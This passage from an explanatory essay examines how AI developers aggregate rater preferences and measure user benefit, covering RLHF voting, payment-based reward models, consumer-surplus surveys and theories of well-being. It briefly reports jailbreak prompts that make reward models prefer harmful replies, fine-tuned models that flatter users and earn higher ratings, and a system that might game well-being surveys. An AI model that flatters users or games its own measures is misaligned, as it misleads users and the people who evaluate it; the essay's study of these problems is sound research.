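Developers could also collect richer data. Halpern and colleagues report that asking each rater for two comparisons can reveal the different types of voter in a population, under some assumptions about how people's preferences are structured, and that response times help show how strongly people feel. Developers would still have to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's to add the results up.

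### Raters who game the rule

In the five-rater example, the three who like A best can make A win by lying. If two of them pretend to rank C above B, the Borda count becomes 6 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that pooled RLHF gives raters this incentive to lie. For this reason, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats data collection as mechanism design, the study of rules that work even when participants act in their own interest.

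Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single rater can manipulate one recent method for combining diverse preferences. She can move the model almost as far as possible from the best total welfare by exaggerating her views about a feature that nobody actually cares about. A *strategyproof* method, under which no rater can gain by misreporting, can guarantee at most 1/n of the best total when there are n raters. The proof relies on a classic result in voting theory, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options, and both can fall far short of the best total.

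Kleine Buening and colleagues propose taking the median of raters' estimated preferences on each feature, so that a rater whose preference is already above the median gains nothing by exaggerating it. This method is approximately strategyproof and approaches the best total as the number of raters and comparisons grows, but only under restrictive assumptions about which behaviours a model can adopt and which ones the raters have compared. Wojtowicz and colleagues study random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and does what she wants. Nobody has a reason to lie, but in the five-rater example A wins with a 60% chance and B with 40%, so two raters can impose the reply that the other three rank second, however little the two gain by it.

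These are worst-case results. A contractor who rates a stranger's résumé has little reason to cheat. The incentive to cheat is probably stronger when companies learn from public votes on political answers, since campaigners can organise.

### Deciding together

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project to involve the public more directly. The researchers asked roughly 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution, the list of principles that a model uses to judge its own replies during training. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. The software identified two groups with different patterns of opinion. The researchers kept the statements with broad support in both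 groups, merged duplicates and rewrote the resulting list as principles.

The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half. A model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test than a model trained on Anthropic's, and performed about as well in language, mathematics and helpfulness. None of these tests measured whether users were better off.

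Participants voted on one another's statements but did not discuss them, so the result is closer to a function of preferences than to a joint decision. Requiring support from both groups stops the larger one from outvoting the smaller. But it also leaves the most divisive questions out of the constitution, and the model still has to answer users who ask about them. Halpern and colleagues add that a constitution is itself a product of aggregation and that someone has to use discretion when its principles conflict.

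The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, comes closer to deliberation. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It works with small groups in several steps:

1. Each person writes an opinion on a political question.
2. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground.
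3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the winner.
4. Participants criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it in the light of their criticisms.

Across experiments with more than 5,000 people in the UK, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. They also rated the machine's statements as clearer and less biased, and views within groups tended to converge. Results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members roughly matched the UK population.

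A 56% preference is a modest lead, and the same team ran the repeat in the same country. The procedure also includes a vote over predicted preferences, so even this form of deliberation needs a rule for combining them, and that rule is subject to the limits Arrow proved. Deliberation adds a chance for people to object and for others to respond. Someone who mentions Dana's bonus could change every vote in the room, which no formula applied to the original rankings could do.

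### Agreement, legitimacy and people left out

A group can agree and still be wrong about what is good for its members. If none of Dana's colleagues knows about the bonus, they may unanimously approve a letter that costs her 4,000 euros. People may also agree because they are tired or want to be polite. Agreement, like an individual choice, is good evidence of benefit only when Hausman's conditions hold.

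Agreement can also make a decision legitimate. A colleague who loses a fair vote may have good reason to accept the result while still believing that it harms her. *Legitimacy* here concerns who has the right to decide, and it doesn't make the result good for her.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three models of what raters contribute: extension, evidence and authority. The difference between evidence and authority matters when developers choose raters. If ratings are evidence of what benefits users, it makes sense to hire well-informed people and drop those who often contradict themselves. But if raters have authority because they represent the public, dropping them denies them a say.

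Whether raters' answers are treated as evidence or as votes can change the outcome. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some raters have no real opinion and make one up when asked. In two RLHF datasets, removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. Removing them may be a sensible way to improve evidence, but it would need a much stronger defence if the answers were votes, particularly if inconsistency is more common among people who find the questions unfamiliar.

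Outvoted minorities can lose a great deal under a legitimate procedure, as the 40 people who lose 5 each do. Developers can protect them by limiting harm directly. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive methods that maximise total welfare while capping how much any person or group may lose. A cap of 2 per person would rule out the full change in that case. It would also rule it out if 90 people gained 3 each and only 10 lost 5 each, so somebody has to decide whether the protection justifies giving up a net gain of 220.

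Siththaranjan and colleagues tried a different safeguard. Their reward model estimates a range of scores for each reply, and they judge the reply by the bottom of the range, which gives more weight to those who object. They used a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply in 25% of tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. Using the bottom of the range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The disagreement came from giving raters two different instructions, so the result doesn't show how well the method would protect a minority of users.

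These safeguards help people who weren't asked only if developers estimate what those people would lose. Huang and colleagues recruited only Americans, and InstructGPT's raters were a small group of contractors. Coherent extrapolated volition would cover everyone alive, but it relies on predicted wants that nobody can check. A cap on harm can protect children, or people who never use an assistant but are affected by it, only if someone first decides what counts as a harm to them.

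## Benefit as what people would pay

Adding up what many people gain and lose is difficult because their wants have no common unit, but money seems to provide one. If Dana's colleagues would together pay 30 euros for a milder letter and she would pay 10 to send the fierce one, an economist can subtract 10 from 30 without knowing how any of them feels. Governments assess roads and pollution rules in much this way, and researchers have begun to assess AI models similarly.

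On this view, a thing benefits a person by as much as she would pay to have it. Hausman and McPherson are more cautious and treat payments only as evidence of welfare. But a system trained to maximise a sum of money would behave the same way whichever view its developers held, so it matters what goes into the sum.

### Price, payment and surplus

Suppose a company charges 20 euros a month for an assistant, and five people might use it.

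| Person | Most she would pay | Surplus at 20 euros | Surplus if free |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Second | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Third | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| Fourth | 15 | does not buy | 15 |
| Fifth | 5 | does not buy | 5 |
| Total | 145 | 65 | 145 |

Three people subscribe, and the company takes in 60 euros. They pay the same price, although the first values the assistant more than twice as much as the third. Willingness to pay measures this difference, and consumer surplus, which is willingness to pay minus the price, measures how much of the value the buyers keep. If the company makes the assistant free, its revenue falls to zero while the surplus rises from 65 to 145 euros, so revenue would be a poor guide to what users gain.

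For things people already have, economists often ask about willingness to accept instead, which is the least someone would take to give the thing up. Nguyen explains in *What is generative AI worth?* that this amount should equal the person's surplus, because she also stops paying for the product. The first subscriber should therefore give up the assistant for anything over 40 euros a month.

People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. One reason is that a person can't pay more than she has but can demand any amount. If we measure benefit by what people would pay or accept, the result therefore depends on who owns the thing to begin with. Suppose Dana would pay 10 euros for a desk by the window but would want 30 to give it up, while a colleague values it at 20 either way. If Dana has the desk, the colleague won't offer the 30 euros she wants, and if the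 colleague has it, Dana won't offer 20. By this measure, the desk should stay with whoever already has it.

### The Kaldor-Hicks test

Most decisions help some people and hurt others. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed that a change is an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Suppose an update to an AI office assistant is worth 100 euros to managers and costs junior staff 40. The update passes the test because the managers could pay the staff 50 and leave both groups better off, even if they never actually pay.

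If they did pay, the update would be a *Pareto improvement*, which makes some people better off and nobody worse off. Feldman, in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, notes that economists therefore also call the test the potential Pareto improvement test. But the staff don't benefit from money they could have received but didn't. Defenders of the test can answer that over many decisions everyone will gain from some and lose from others. That is plausible when the losses fall at random, but much less so when the same people lose each time.

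The test can also give contradictory results, as the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. Suppose Ann has two apples and Ben has one orange, and a reform would leave Ann with one apple and Ben with two oranges. Both would rather have one of each fruit than two of the same.

- After the reform, Ben could give Ann an orange. She would have one of each, which she prefers to two apples, and he would have one orange, as before. The reform passes.
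- If someone then proposes undoing the reform, Ann could give Ben one of her two apples. He would have one of each, which he prefers to two oranges, and she would have one apple, as she did under the reform. Undoing it passes too.

A developer who used the test to choose between two versions of a model could in principle approve an update and then approve rolling it back. *Scitovsky reversals and practical benefit-cost analysis* describes how lawyers and philosophers have used such reversals to attack cost-benefit analysis as a whole.

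Economists liked the test partly because it seemed to avoid comparing one person's gain with another's loss. The London Review of Books' *On Ethics and Economics* objects that economists identify efficient states without such comparisons and then call those states better, a claim that usually requires them. Most scholars who apply economics to law claim to follow Kaldor and Hicks but add up consumer surplus instead, according to Glick and Lozada, who consider this older idea even more flawed.

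### Posner's case for wealth, and Dworkin's reply

The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner treated wealth as the goal itself, arguing that judges should maximise it. He defined a society's wealth as the total value of everything in it, measured by what people would pay for things they lack and what they would demand to sell things they own. In *The Value of Wealth* (Posner, 1980), he argued that this principle explains many common law rules and is also an ethically attractive guide to policy.

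Posner gave several reasons for the ethical claim. A utilitarian who wants to maximise happiness has no good way to measure it, and has to weigh a thief's pleasure against his victim's distress. Posner's judge only has to ask whether the thief would pay the owner's price. People also usually earn money by providing something others want, so Posner thought pursuing wealth would encourage hard work and honest dealing. Finally, he appealed to consent. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses has accepted that risk in advance. Drivers might similarly accept a rule that sometimes leaves them without compensation if it makes insurance cheaper for everyone. This is a decent argument for drivers who face similar risks, but not for someone too poor ever to outbid anyone.

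The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied in *Is Wealth a Value?* (Dworkin, 1980) with a story about a book. Derek owns the book and would sell it for 2 dollars, and Amartya would pay 3. A tyrant takes it from Derek, gives it to Amartya and pays Derek nothing. Wealth in Posner's sense has risen by a dollar, but Dworkin thinks the world is not better in any respect.

In a second version, Derek is poor, ill and miserable. The book is one of his few comforts, and he would sell it for 2 dollars only because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and would pay 3 dollars on the off chance that he reads it one day. The transfer again adds a dollar of wealth but clearly does more harm than good.

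Under Posner's theory, voluntary trade is preferable where people can bargain easily, and Derek and Amartya could have traded. That limits what judges may do, but it doesn't show that the extra dollar is worth anything in itself. Dworkin also argued that wealth can't determine who should own what in the first place, because what people would pay or accept depends on what they already own. The same applies to what people would pay or accept for the window desk.

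Dworkin considered a more modest defence that treats wealth as a "false target". A society might get more of what it really values by aiming at wealth than by aiming at that value directly. This seems the most promising way to defend money as a training objective too, but anyone who uses it would have to identify the real target and show that it rises with wealth.

### Correcting for income

Derek asks for so little because he is poor. To see how far wealth can distort the measure, suppose that a person with $10,000 would pay up to $5 for a better reply from an assistant, and a person with $1,000,000 would pay up to $50. Measured in money, the richer person gains ten times as much.

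Now suppose that utility is the natural logarithm of wealth, so that doubling anyone's wealth adds the same amount of utility. The reply is worth as much to each person as the utility she would lose by paying her maximum:

- ln(10,000) − ln(9,995) ≈ 0.00050 for the poorer person;
- ln(1,000,000) − ln(999,950) ≈ 0.00005 for the richer person.

The poorer person therefore gains about ten times as much. Econlib's *When Is a Change a Good Thing?* argues more generally that we have no grounds to assume a 100-dollar benefit to one person exactly offsets a 100-dollar cost to another.

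The standard repair is to multiply each person's gain in money by a *distributional weight* before adding the gains up:

weight = (reference wealth / person's wealth)^η

η (eta) sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Logarithmic utility corresponds to η = 1. If the poorer person's wealth is the reference, her 5 dollars count as 5 for any value of η.

| η | Weight on the richer person | Her 50 dollars count as | Who gains more |
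|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | the richer, 10 times |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | neither |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 | the poorer, 10 times |
| 1.3 | 0.0025 | 0.13 | the poorer, about 40 times |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | the poorer, 1,000 times |

The British Treasury's guidance on appraising policies uses 1.3. The table shows how much the weights depend on this number, which can't be inferred from what people buy. Using the weights also requires assuming that people with the same wealth get the same utility from an extra dollar. Measuring benefit in money seemed to avoid this kind of comparison between people.

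Some economists would leave the sums unweighted and help poorer people through taxes instead. That may be sensible for a government, but an AI company doesn't set taxes. If it tunes its assistant to unweighted payments, it can't count on anyone to make up for what poorer users lose.

### Training a model on payments

The labels in ordinary RLHF record which reply a rater preferred, but not how strongly. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that rankings alone, which they call ordinal data, can't always identify the model that someone would prefer overall. They therefore ask raters how much they would pay to get the better reply.

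The proof uses two models that differ on only two prompts. Suppose the first model gives the better answer to a medical question and the second writes the better poem. Two developers agree on which reply is better in each case, but one cares more about medicine and the other about poetry. They would supply identical rankings, so any method that uses only rankings must give both developers the same model. One of them will get the model she likes less, however many rankings they supply.

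The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't solve this, because it scores an improvement only by how often people choose it. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone would choose correct spelling over a spelling mistake, and accurate health information over dangerous advice, so both improvements get the same score.

With payments, training can fit the size of the improvement directly. If w is what a rater would pay to get reply B instead of A, the reward model minimises the sum, over all judgements, of

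(r(B) − r(A) − w)²

Suppose 70 of 100 raters again choose the fierce letter A for Dana, but would pay only 1 dollar for it. The other 30 notice the bonus and would pay 20 dollars for B. The gap that minimises squared error is the average payment, (30 × 20 − 70 × 1) / 100, or 5.30 dollars in favour of B. Bradley-Terry would put A ahead by 0.85.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that with enough of this data, their method always finds the best available model, if the payments accurately measure how strong preferences are. They collected more than 25,000 judgements from five labellers, who said that naming a sum took about 6–10% longer than just choosing a reply. One labeller placed a high value on getting a list of common data structures instead of a spreadsheet error message. A pair with a very low value contained two accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family", one slightly more formal.

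Whitfill and Slocum tested two models on pairs kept out of training. The model trained on payments predicted payments with 55.92% less squared error than the one trained on rankings, which suggests that the labellers weren't naming sums at random. But the test favours the model trained on payments, because only that model had learned to predict them.

Their other results compare DPO, which uses only rankings, with a version of DPO that uses payments:

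| Test | Rankings | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Selects the model the labeller prefers overall | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Outputs the preferred reply | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as Claude judged it | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| The same, where replies differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, where replies differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
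| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The first row comes from a simplified experiment with 401 cases, which is the most direct test of the proof. The two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which model they preferred overall. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the payment method was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%.

The remaining rows come from full training runs on Mistral-7B, a small model. They fit the theory, since the payment method was less accurate on style but did better on pairs that mattered more. The gains are modest, though. The model's win rate against GPT-4 was 5.9% instead of 3.8%, an increase of more than half, but it still lost far more often than it won. In another experiment, payment-style data raised the average reward by 50%, but an existing reward model supplied both the training labels and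 the final scores, so no people were involved.

The study doesn't support market value as a target. Nobody paid anything, and money serves as a familiar scale for saying how much one reply matters compared with another. Whitfill and Slocum say that they want to satisfy the developer's preference, so they aren't trying to add up benefits to users. They also divide the sums each labeller names by their standard deviation, a measure of how much those sums vary, so a rich labeller who names sums ten times as large has no extra influence. But this also hides the difference between a labeller who cares intensely about many prompts and one who barely cares about any.

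### Bids and implied prices

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people to price whole models. Their 530 participants, from 52 countries, each talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which, then rated them and named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, between 0 and 10 dollars. The bids followed the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. When the purchase is real, a person names her maximum, the experimenter draws a price at random, and she buys at that price if it is no higher than her bid. Bidding above her true maximum risks a purchase she'll regret, and bidding below it risks missing a bargain, so she does best to bid honestly. In *PRISM-X* the purchase was hypothetical, which removes that incentive.

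Participants bid 43 cents a week more for a model fine-tuned on their own past preferences than for a generic model, and 33 cents more for one fine-tuned on everybody's. They bid 22 cents less than for the generic model when a model only had personal information in its prompt. Average ratings put the four models in the same order. For a given person and conversation topic, bids and ratings picked out the same best model 72.3% of the time. They matched behavioural signals, such as which model a person wrote to first or how much she wrote to it, only about 30–39% of the time.

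The agreement between bids and ratings suggests that people understood the question, but bids aren't a separate check on benefit, because the same person gave both answers shortly after the same conversation. An AI grader found the fine-tuned models more sycophantic and more likely to act like a friend, and participants gave higher ratings to replies with those traits. If flattery raises ratings, it may well raise bids too.

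Willingness to pay can also be inferred from choices, including those an AI system makes for someone else. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had language models choose between pairs of hotel rooms for a user. They then fitted a formula that scores each room by giving a weight to each feature, including price. If a harbour view adds 0.6 to a room's score and every extra 100 Hong Kong dollars subtracts 0.2, the model's implied willingness to pay for the view is 300 Hong Kong dollars.

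The models' implied willingness to pay was generally higher than that of human guests in an earlier study. Telling a model that the user was a student on a budget lowered it, and describing a business traveller whose company was paying raised it. Reusens and colleagues treat the human figures as a reference, not as the right answer. An agent that books Dana's hotel has to trade money against comfort, and this method at least lets her see how much it would spend for more.

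### What people would need to be paid to give up AI

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated what AI tools as a whole are worth to Americans. In March 2026 they asked each user whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for one sum, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They kept 1,908 answers after removing unreliable ones, and built a demand curve from the share of people who refused each sum.

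The average user would need to be paid $124.50 to go without AI for a month. Multiplying this by 12 months and about 115 million adult users gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year. For comparison, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite worldwide consumer revenue from these tools of about $14.2 billion in 2025. Nguyen reports a newer surplus estimate of $183 billion for July 2026, when there were more users than in March but the value per user was slightly lower.

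The median, however, was only about 11 dollars. (The paper gives two figures for 2025, 3.39 and 2.27 dollars, so the size of the increase is unclear.) If every user had the median value, the total would be about 16 billion dollars a year. Much of the difference comes from the roughly 12% of respondents who refused even 500 dollars. The calculation caps everyone at 500, so they contribute about 0.12 × 500 = 60 dollars to the mean, roughly half of it.

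The cap may make the total too low. The total may also be too high, because nobody had to give anything up and people often answer hypothetical questions about money differently from real ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues recruited their sample online, and they acknowledge that losing AI for a year might hurt someone more than twelve times as much as losing it for a month. People's answers were only weakly associated with income, which slightly eases the concern that the estimate is distorted in favour of the rich. The estimate leaves out harms and benefits to others, and effects such as digital addiction and the loss of expertise. It is good evidence that a minority of users would be very reluctant to lose these tools, but much weaker evidence about how much better off the tools make people.

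### Facebook and TikTok

Two experiments on social media show how much the answers to those questions can differ. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and three colleagues asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about 100 dollars and the mean about 180. The researchers then randomly chose a group from those who would accept 102 dollars or less, paid them to deactivate before the 2018 midterm elections, and compared them with similar users who stayed on.

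Deactivating Facebook freed up about an hour a day. People spent more time with friends and family, and watched more television alone. Their self-reported well-being rose slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations on an index, but they knew less about the news. Afterwards, they used Facebook less than the comparison group and asked for up to 14% less money to give it up again.

If 100 dollars measured Facebook's benefit to a typical user, losing it should have made people worse off. The fall in their asking price suggests that some had overestimated how much they would miss it. But the experiment didn't include the users who demanded the most money, and Facebook might have benefits that a well-being survey misses, such as helping people keep up with the news. Allcott and colleagues conclude that standard measures may overstate consumer surplus.

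In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and three colleagues describe a different problem. They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. On average, students wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. The researchers then asked what students would accept or pay if the other participating students at their university left too. On average, students would instead pay $28 to have everyone, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram. The experiment was incentivised, so the answers could have real consequences.

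Researchers usually estimate consumer surplus by asking each person to imagine leaving while everyone else stays. If being the only one without TikTok is unpleasant, part of the 59 dollars is compensation for being left out. Adding up these sums then counts a harm that TikTok causes as part of its value. No student can avoid this harm by making better choices, since each is better off staying as long as the others stay.

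Brynjolfsson and colleagues also asked people what they would accept to give up AI while everyone else kept it. Imagine 100 applicants for one job who all use an assistant to polish their letters. Each might demand 50 euros to stop, because an unpolished letter would look careless next to the others. That adds up to a surplus of 5,000 euros. If they all stopped, somebody would still get the job, and most of the others might be no worse off. Many uses of AI, such as looking up a recipe, don't involve this kind of competition. To find out how much of the 172 billion dollars comes from uses that do, researchers would have to ask people what they would accept if everyone else gave up AI too.

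### Economically valuable work

AI companies also use money to describe what their systems can do. OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition describes capability rather than benefit, since a system could meet it while all the gains went to its owners. The Charter separately commits OpenAI to ensuring that such systems benefit all of humanity.

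In September 2025 OpenAI introduced GDPval, a test of how well models do paid work. OpenAI chose nine sectors that contribute heavily to American gross domestic product (GDP), then selected 44 occupations with large total wages that consist mostly of knowledge work. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their jobs, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts from the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which was which. In the first results, the best model matched or beat the professional on 47.6% of tasks. Three months later, OpenAI reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2.

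GDPval uses money only to choose which occupations to cover. Experts then say whether they prefer the model's work or a human's, so the result is a judgement of quality, much like an RLHF rating from better-informed raters. The test doesn't measure what a client would pay for the work or whether it leaves anyone better off a month later. If an expert prefers a model's advertising campaign to a human's, the model wins even if its campaign sells people something they will regret buying.

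Wages and GDP also leave out a lot. Nguyen points out that GDP excludes unpaid work such as volunteering and caring for children or elderly relatives, and that accidents and pollution can raise it because people spend money on repairs. A friend who reminded Dana about her bonus would save her 4,000 euros but add nothing to GDP.

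## Benefit as what is good for a person

Suppose Dana reads the warning about her bonus, understands it, and still wants to send the fierce letter. If benefit depends on what she wants or would pay for, sending it may well be best for her. On other theories, she can be wrong about her own good even when she has all the facts. A hedonist would judge the letter by how she will feel over the coming months, and an objective list theorist would judge it by its effects on things such as her friendships and health.

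### Hedonism and the experience machine

Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's version, the value of an experience depends only on its intensity and duration, so Dana's desire to send the letter doesn't count. If sending it gives her two hours of triumph at an intensity of 5, then ten hours of worry about the rent at an intensity of 3, she ends up 20 units worse off (2 × 5 − 10 × 3 = −20).

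Hedonism is plausible because it is hard to see how anything could benefit someone who never enjoys it. But adding up pleasures can give strange results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares eighty years of a fulfilling human life with the life of an oyster that feels only faint pleasure but can live for any length of time. If the human life is worth a million units and the oyster gains one a day, the oyster has the better life after about 2,740 years. John Stuart Mill answered that some pleasures, such as reading Shakespeare, are of a higher quality than others. But if higher quality makes a pleasure more valuable without making it more pleasant, pleasantness isn't the only thing that matters.

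The philosopher Robert Nozick raised the best-known objection. He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as the experience of writing a great novel. You wouldn't know you were on the machine, and it would never break down. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things and not just feel as if they were doing them.

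Hedonists can reply that this reaction is useful but mistaken. People who constantly pursue pleasure tend to get less of it than people who become absorbed in a game or a friendship for its own sake. We would therefore expect people to value real friends for more than the pleasure they bring, even if only the pleasure mattered. Reluctance to plug in may also reflect a dislike of drastic change. But that dislike doesn't apply when we compare two people who have identical experiences from birth to death, one with real friends and one with imitations supplied by a machine. Hedonism implies that their lives were equally good for them, which many people find hard to accept.

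### Lists, human nature and endorsement

An objective list theorist can say that the second person lacked something good, friends, and that Rawls's grass-counting mathematician, however well informed, is missing out. Critics ask how anyone knows what belongs on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers that we have only reflective judgement to go on, but that this is equally true of hedonism and desire theories. We can at least test a list for gaps, using a method that goes back to Aristotle. If adding knowledge would improve a life that already has friendship and pleasure, a list with only those two items is incomplete.

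The hardest case for a list theory is a person who is unmoved by the things on the list. Suppose the list includes appreciating great music, and Dana's aunt takes her to the opera every month. Dana follows the plot, notices the fine singing and is bored throughout. A strict list theorist has to say that these evenings are good for Dana in at least one respect, which critics call élitist. The theorist could accept this and reply that a theory can be both élitist and true. The theorist could also add autonomy to the list, so that making Dana go is bad for her in another respect, but that doesn't explain how the music is good for her.

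*Perfectionism* tries to explain why items belong on the list. It holds that things are good for people because they develop or exercise characteristic human capacities, which gives the value of knowledge and friendship a common source. Aristotle argued that the characteristic human activity is reasoning, so a good human life consists in reasoning well, in accordance with the virtues. But an excellent human being may not have the life that is best for her. A soldier who dies bravely might be admirable and still be worse off. Perfectionists also have trouble explaining why taking a painkiller for a headache seems good for someone even if she exercises no particular capacity afterward.

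On *hybrid* theories, something benefits a person only if it is worth having and she also enjoys it or wants it. The opera does Dana no good unless she comes to like it, and the mathematician gains little from counting grass however much she loves it. Hybrid theories satisfy Railton's requirement that a person's good connect with something she finds attractive, and they avoid the experience machine objection. The hardest case for them is probably someone too depressed to care about anything. If her friends keep visiting and she feels nothing, a strict hybrid theory implies that their company is no good to her at the time, though it may help her to recover. Many people would say that she is lucky to have them even then.

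### What people are able to do and be

The capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum focuses on what people are able to do and be, which a list of their possessions doesn't show. For example, a two-storey house that is safe shelter for one person may be dangerous for another who can no longer manage the stairs.

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn the approach into a formal model for AI. They write

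b = f(x; s, c)

where x stands for a person's resources, c for her characteristics, such as her health and skills, and s for conditions in her society. The function f is the way she uses what she has, and b is the resulting set of "functionings", the things she does and is. Reading a library book takes a library she can reach, eyesight, literacy and a society that lets her in. By choosing different resources and uses, she can reach different values of b, and together these make up her freedom.

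The model then adds a minimum level for each basic capability. Nussbaum lists ten such capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, affiliation with others and play. London and Heidari use "real freedom" to mean the set of a person's options that meet every minimum. Everyone is entitled to at least one such option, but nobody has to take it. For example, someone who works long hours because she loves her job is in a different position from someone who works the same hours but would starve if she stopped.

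Above the minimum, benefit depends on the person's own plans. The model scores each option separately on each of her goals and never adds the scores up. Suppose Dana cares about her career and her family, and can choose between lives that score (7, 4) and (5, 6) on those goals. Neither life is better for both. An assistant that finds her a job worth (7, 6) has clearly helped her. An assistant that leaves her with only (8, 3) has wronged her, because an interaction is permissible only if each of her best options remains available or is replaced by one at least as good on every goal.

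This allows London and Heidari to separate weak from meaningful benefit. A smart speaker that plays music without a phone gives its owner a new option, which is a weak benefit. A meaningful benefit must improve her basic capabilities or her ability to pursue her considered plans. Those plans have to be well informed, so above the minimum the model is close to the informed wants account. Only the minimum is independent of what she wants, and even that assumes that everyone has an interest in being able to form and revise a plan of life. The approach therefore gives firmer guidance on what an assistant must not take away than on what it should recommend. A system would also have to estimate lives that Dana could have chosen but didn't, which records of her behaviour don't show. London and Heidari offer the model as a shared vocabulary for engineers and ethicists, and don't intend anyone to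 automate it at present.

### Asking people how they feel

The most direct way to learn how someone is doing is to ask. In questionnaires from Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, people report how happy or unhappy they usually feel and how satisfied they are with their life as a whole. The two answers can differ. A new parent, for example, may be exhausted and irritable for months yet more satisfied with life than ever.

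Averaging reports of mood makes most sense if hedonism is true. Life satisfaction fits better with the view that a person's own judgment of her life determines how well it is going. Either measure can also serve as evidence for well-being under other theories, since people who are ill or lonely tend to feel worse. But an average ignores the order in which moods occur. Moods of 2, 4, 6 and 8 over four years have the same average as 8, 6, 4 and 2, and some philosophers think the improving life is better.

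Nozick's objection also matters in practice. An assistant that convincingly plays a devoted friend could improve a user's mood and life satisfaction, and the survey would record this as a success. A system trained on such surveys could also learn to cheer people up just before the question appears. *Positive Alignment* recommends that researchers track mood and loneliness over long periods, along with changes in autonomy, skill and resilience. A user might feel better each month while becoming less able to cope without the assistant.

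### Waiting for results

Later outcomes such as health, savings or exam results don't depend on how a reply made someone feel. If pupils who use an AI tutor get 90% of their homework right, but only 50% of a test they sit without it a month later, the test score is the better guide to what they learned. *Positive Alignment* suggests measuring "scaffolded success", where the assistant helps users finish a task while building their skills to do it alone.

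A hedonist can also use these figures to predict how people will feel. But a system trained to raise test scores treats learning as good whether or not the pupil cares about it, as an objective list theorist does. That is reasonable for schoolchildren, but an adult who asks for help with a tax form may want it finished without learning tax law. Outcome data also mostly cover what institutions already record, so a health system will have Dana's blood pressure on file but not the state of her friendships. And if her savings grow after she takes an assistant's advice, the advice may not be the cause.

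*Positive Alignment* proposes measuring immediate changes in a user's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others, which one psychological theory treats as basic needs. This is quicker than waiting to see how people fare later, but someone would still have to show that these changes predict those later outcomes.

### Rubrics and written principles

Experts can grade a reply without waiting for its consequences. Fortune's *Chatbots are becoming mental health tools before they are ready* (2026) reports tests by mpathic, a company founded by clinical psychologists. Leading models were generally good at detecting direct suicide threats but worse at detecting when a user needed pushback rather than reassurance. Users may well rate reassurance highly, so a clinician's rubric can supply information that user ratings leave out.

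Such a rubric works only if an outsider can judge what is good for someone. An objective list theorist readily accepts that outsiders can, and a desire theorist can accept it where experts predict a person's later wants better than she does. A rubric is least reliable on matters specific to one person. Pushback that helps most anxious users may be wrong for a user whose fear of her partner is justified, and a grader who sees only the transcript may be unable to tell whether the fear is justified.

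Written principles can express any theory of what is good for a person. "Make users feel better" is hedonist, "help users get what they want" expresses a desire theory, and "protect users' friendships" fits an objective-list theory. The advantage of written principles is that outsiders can read them and object. According to *Positive Alignment*, OpenAI and Anthropic now go beyond prohibitions in their published documents and ask models to be curious, warm and honest. These are mostly virtues of the assistant, though, and a virtuous assistant still needs some idea of what is good for Dana. Principles also conflict, for instance when honesty would take away someone's comfort. A language model that applies them during training has to settle such conflicts, and *Positive Alignment* warns that it then acts as a "black-box moral arbiter".

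### The Positive Alignment programme

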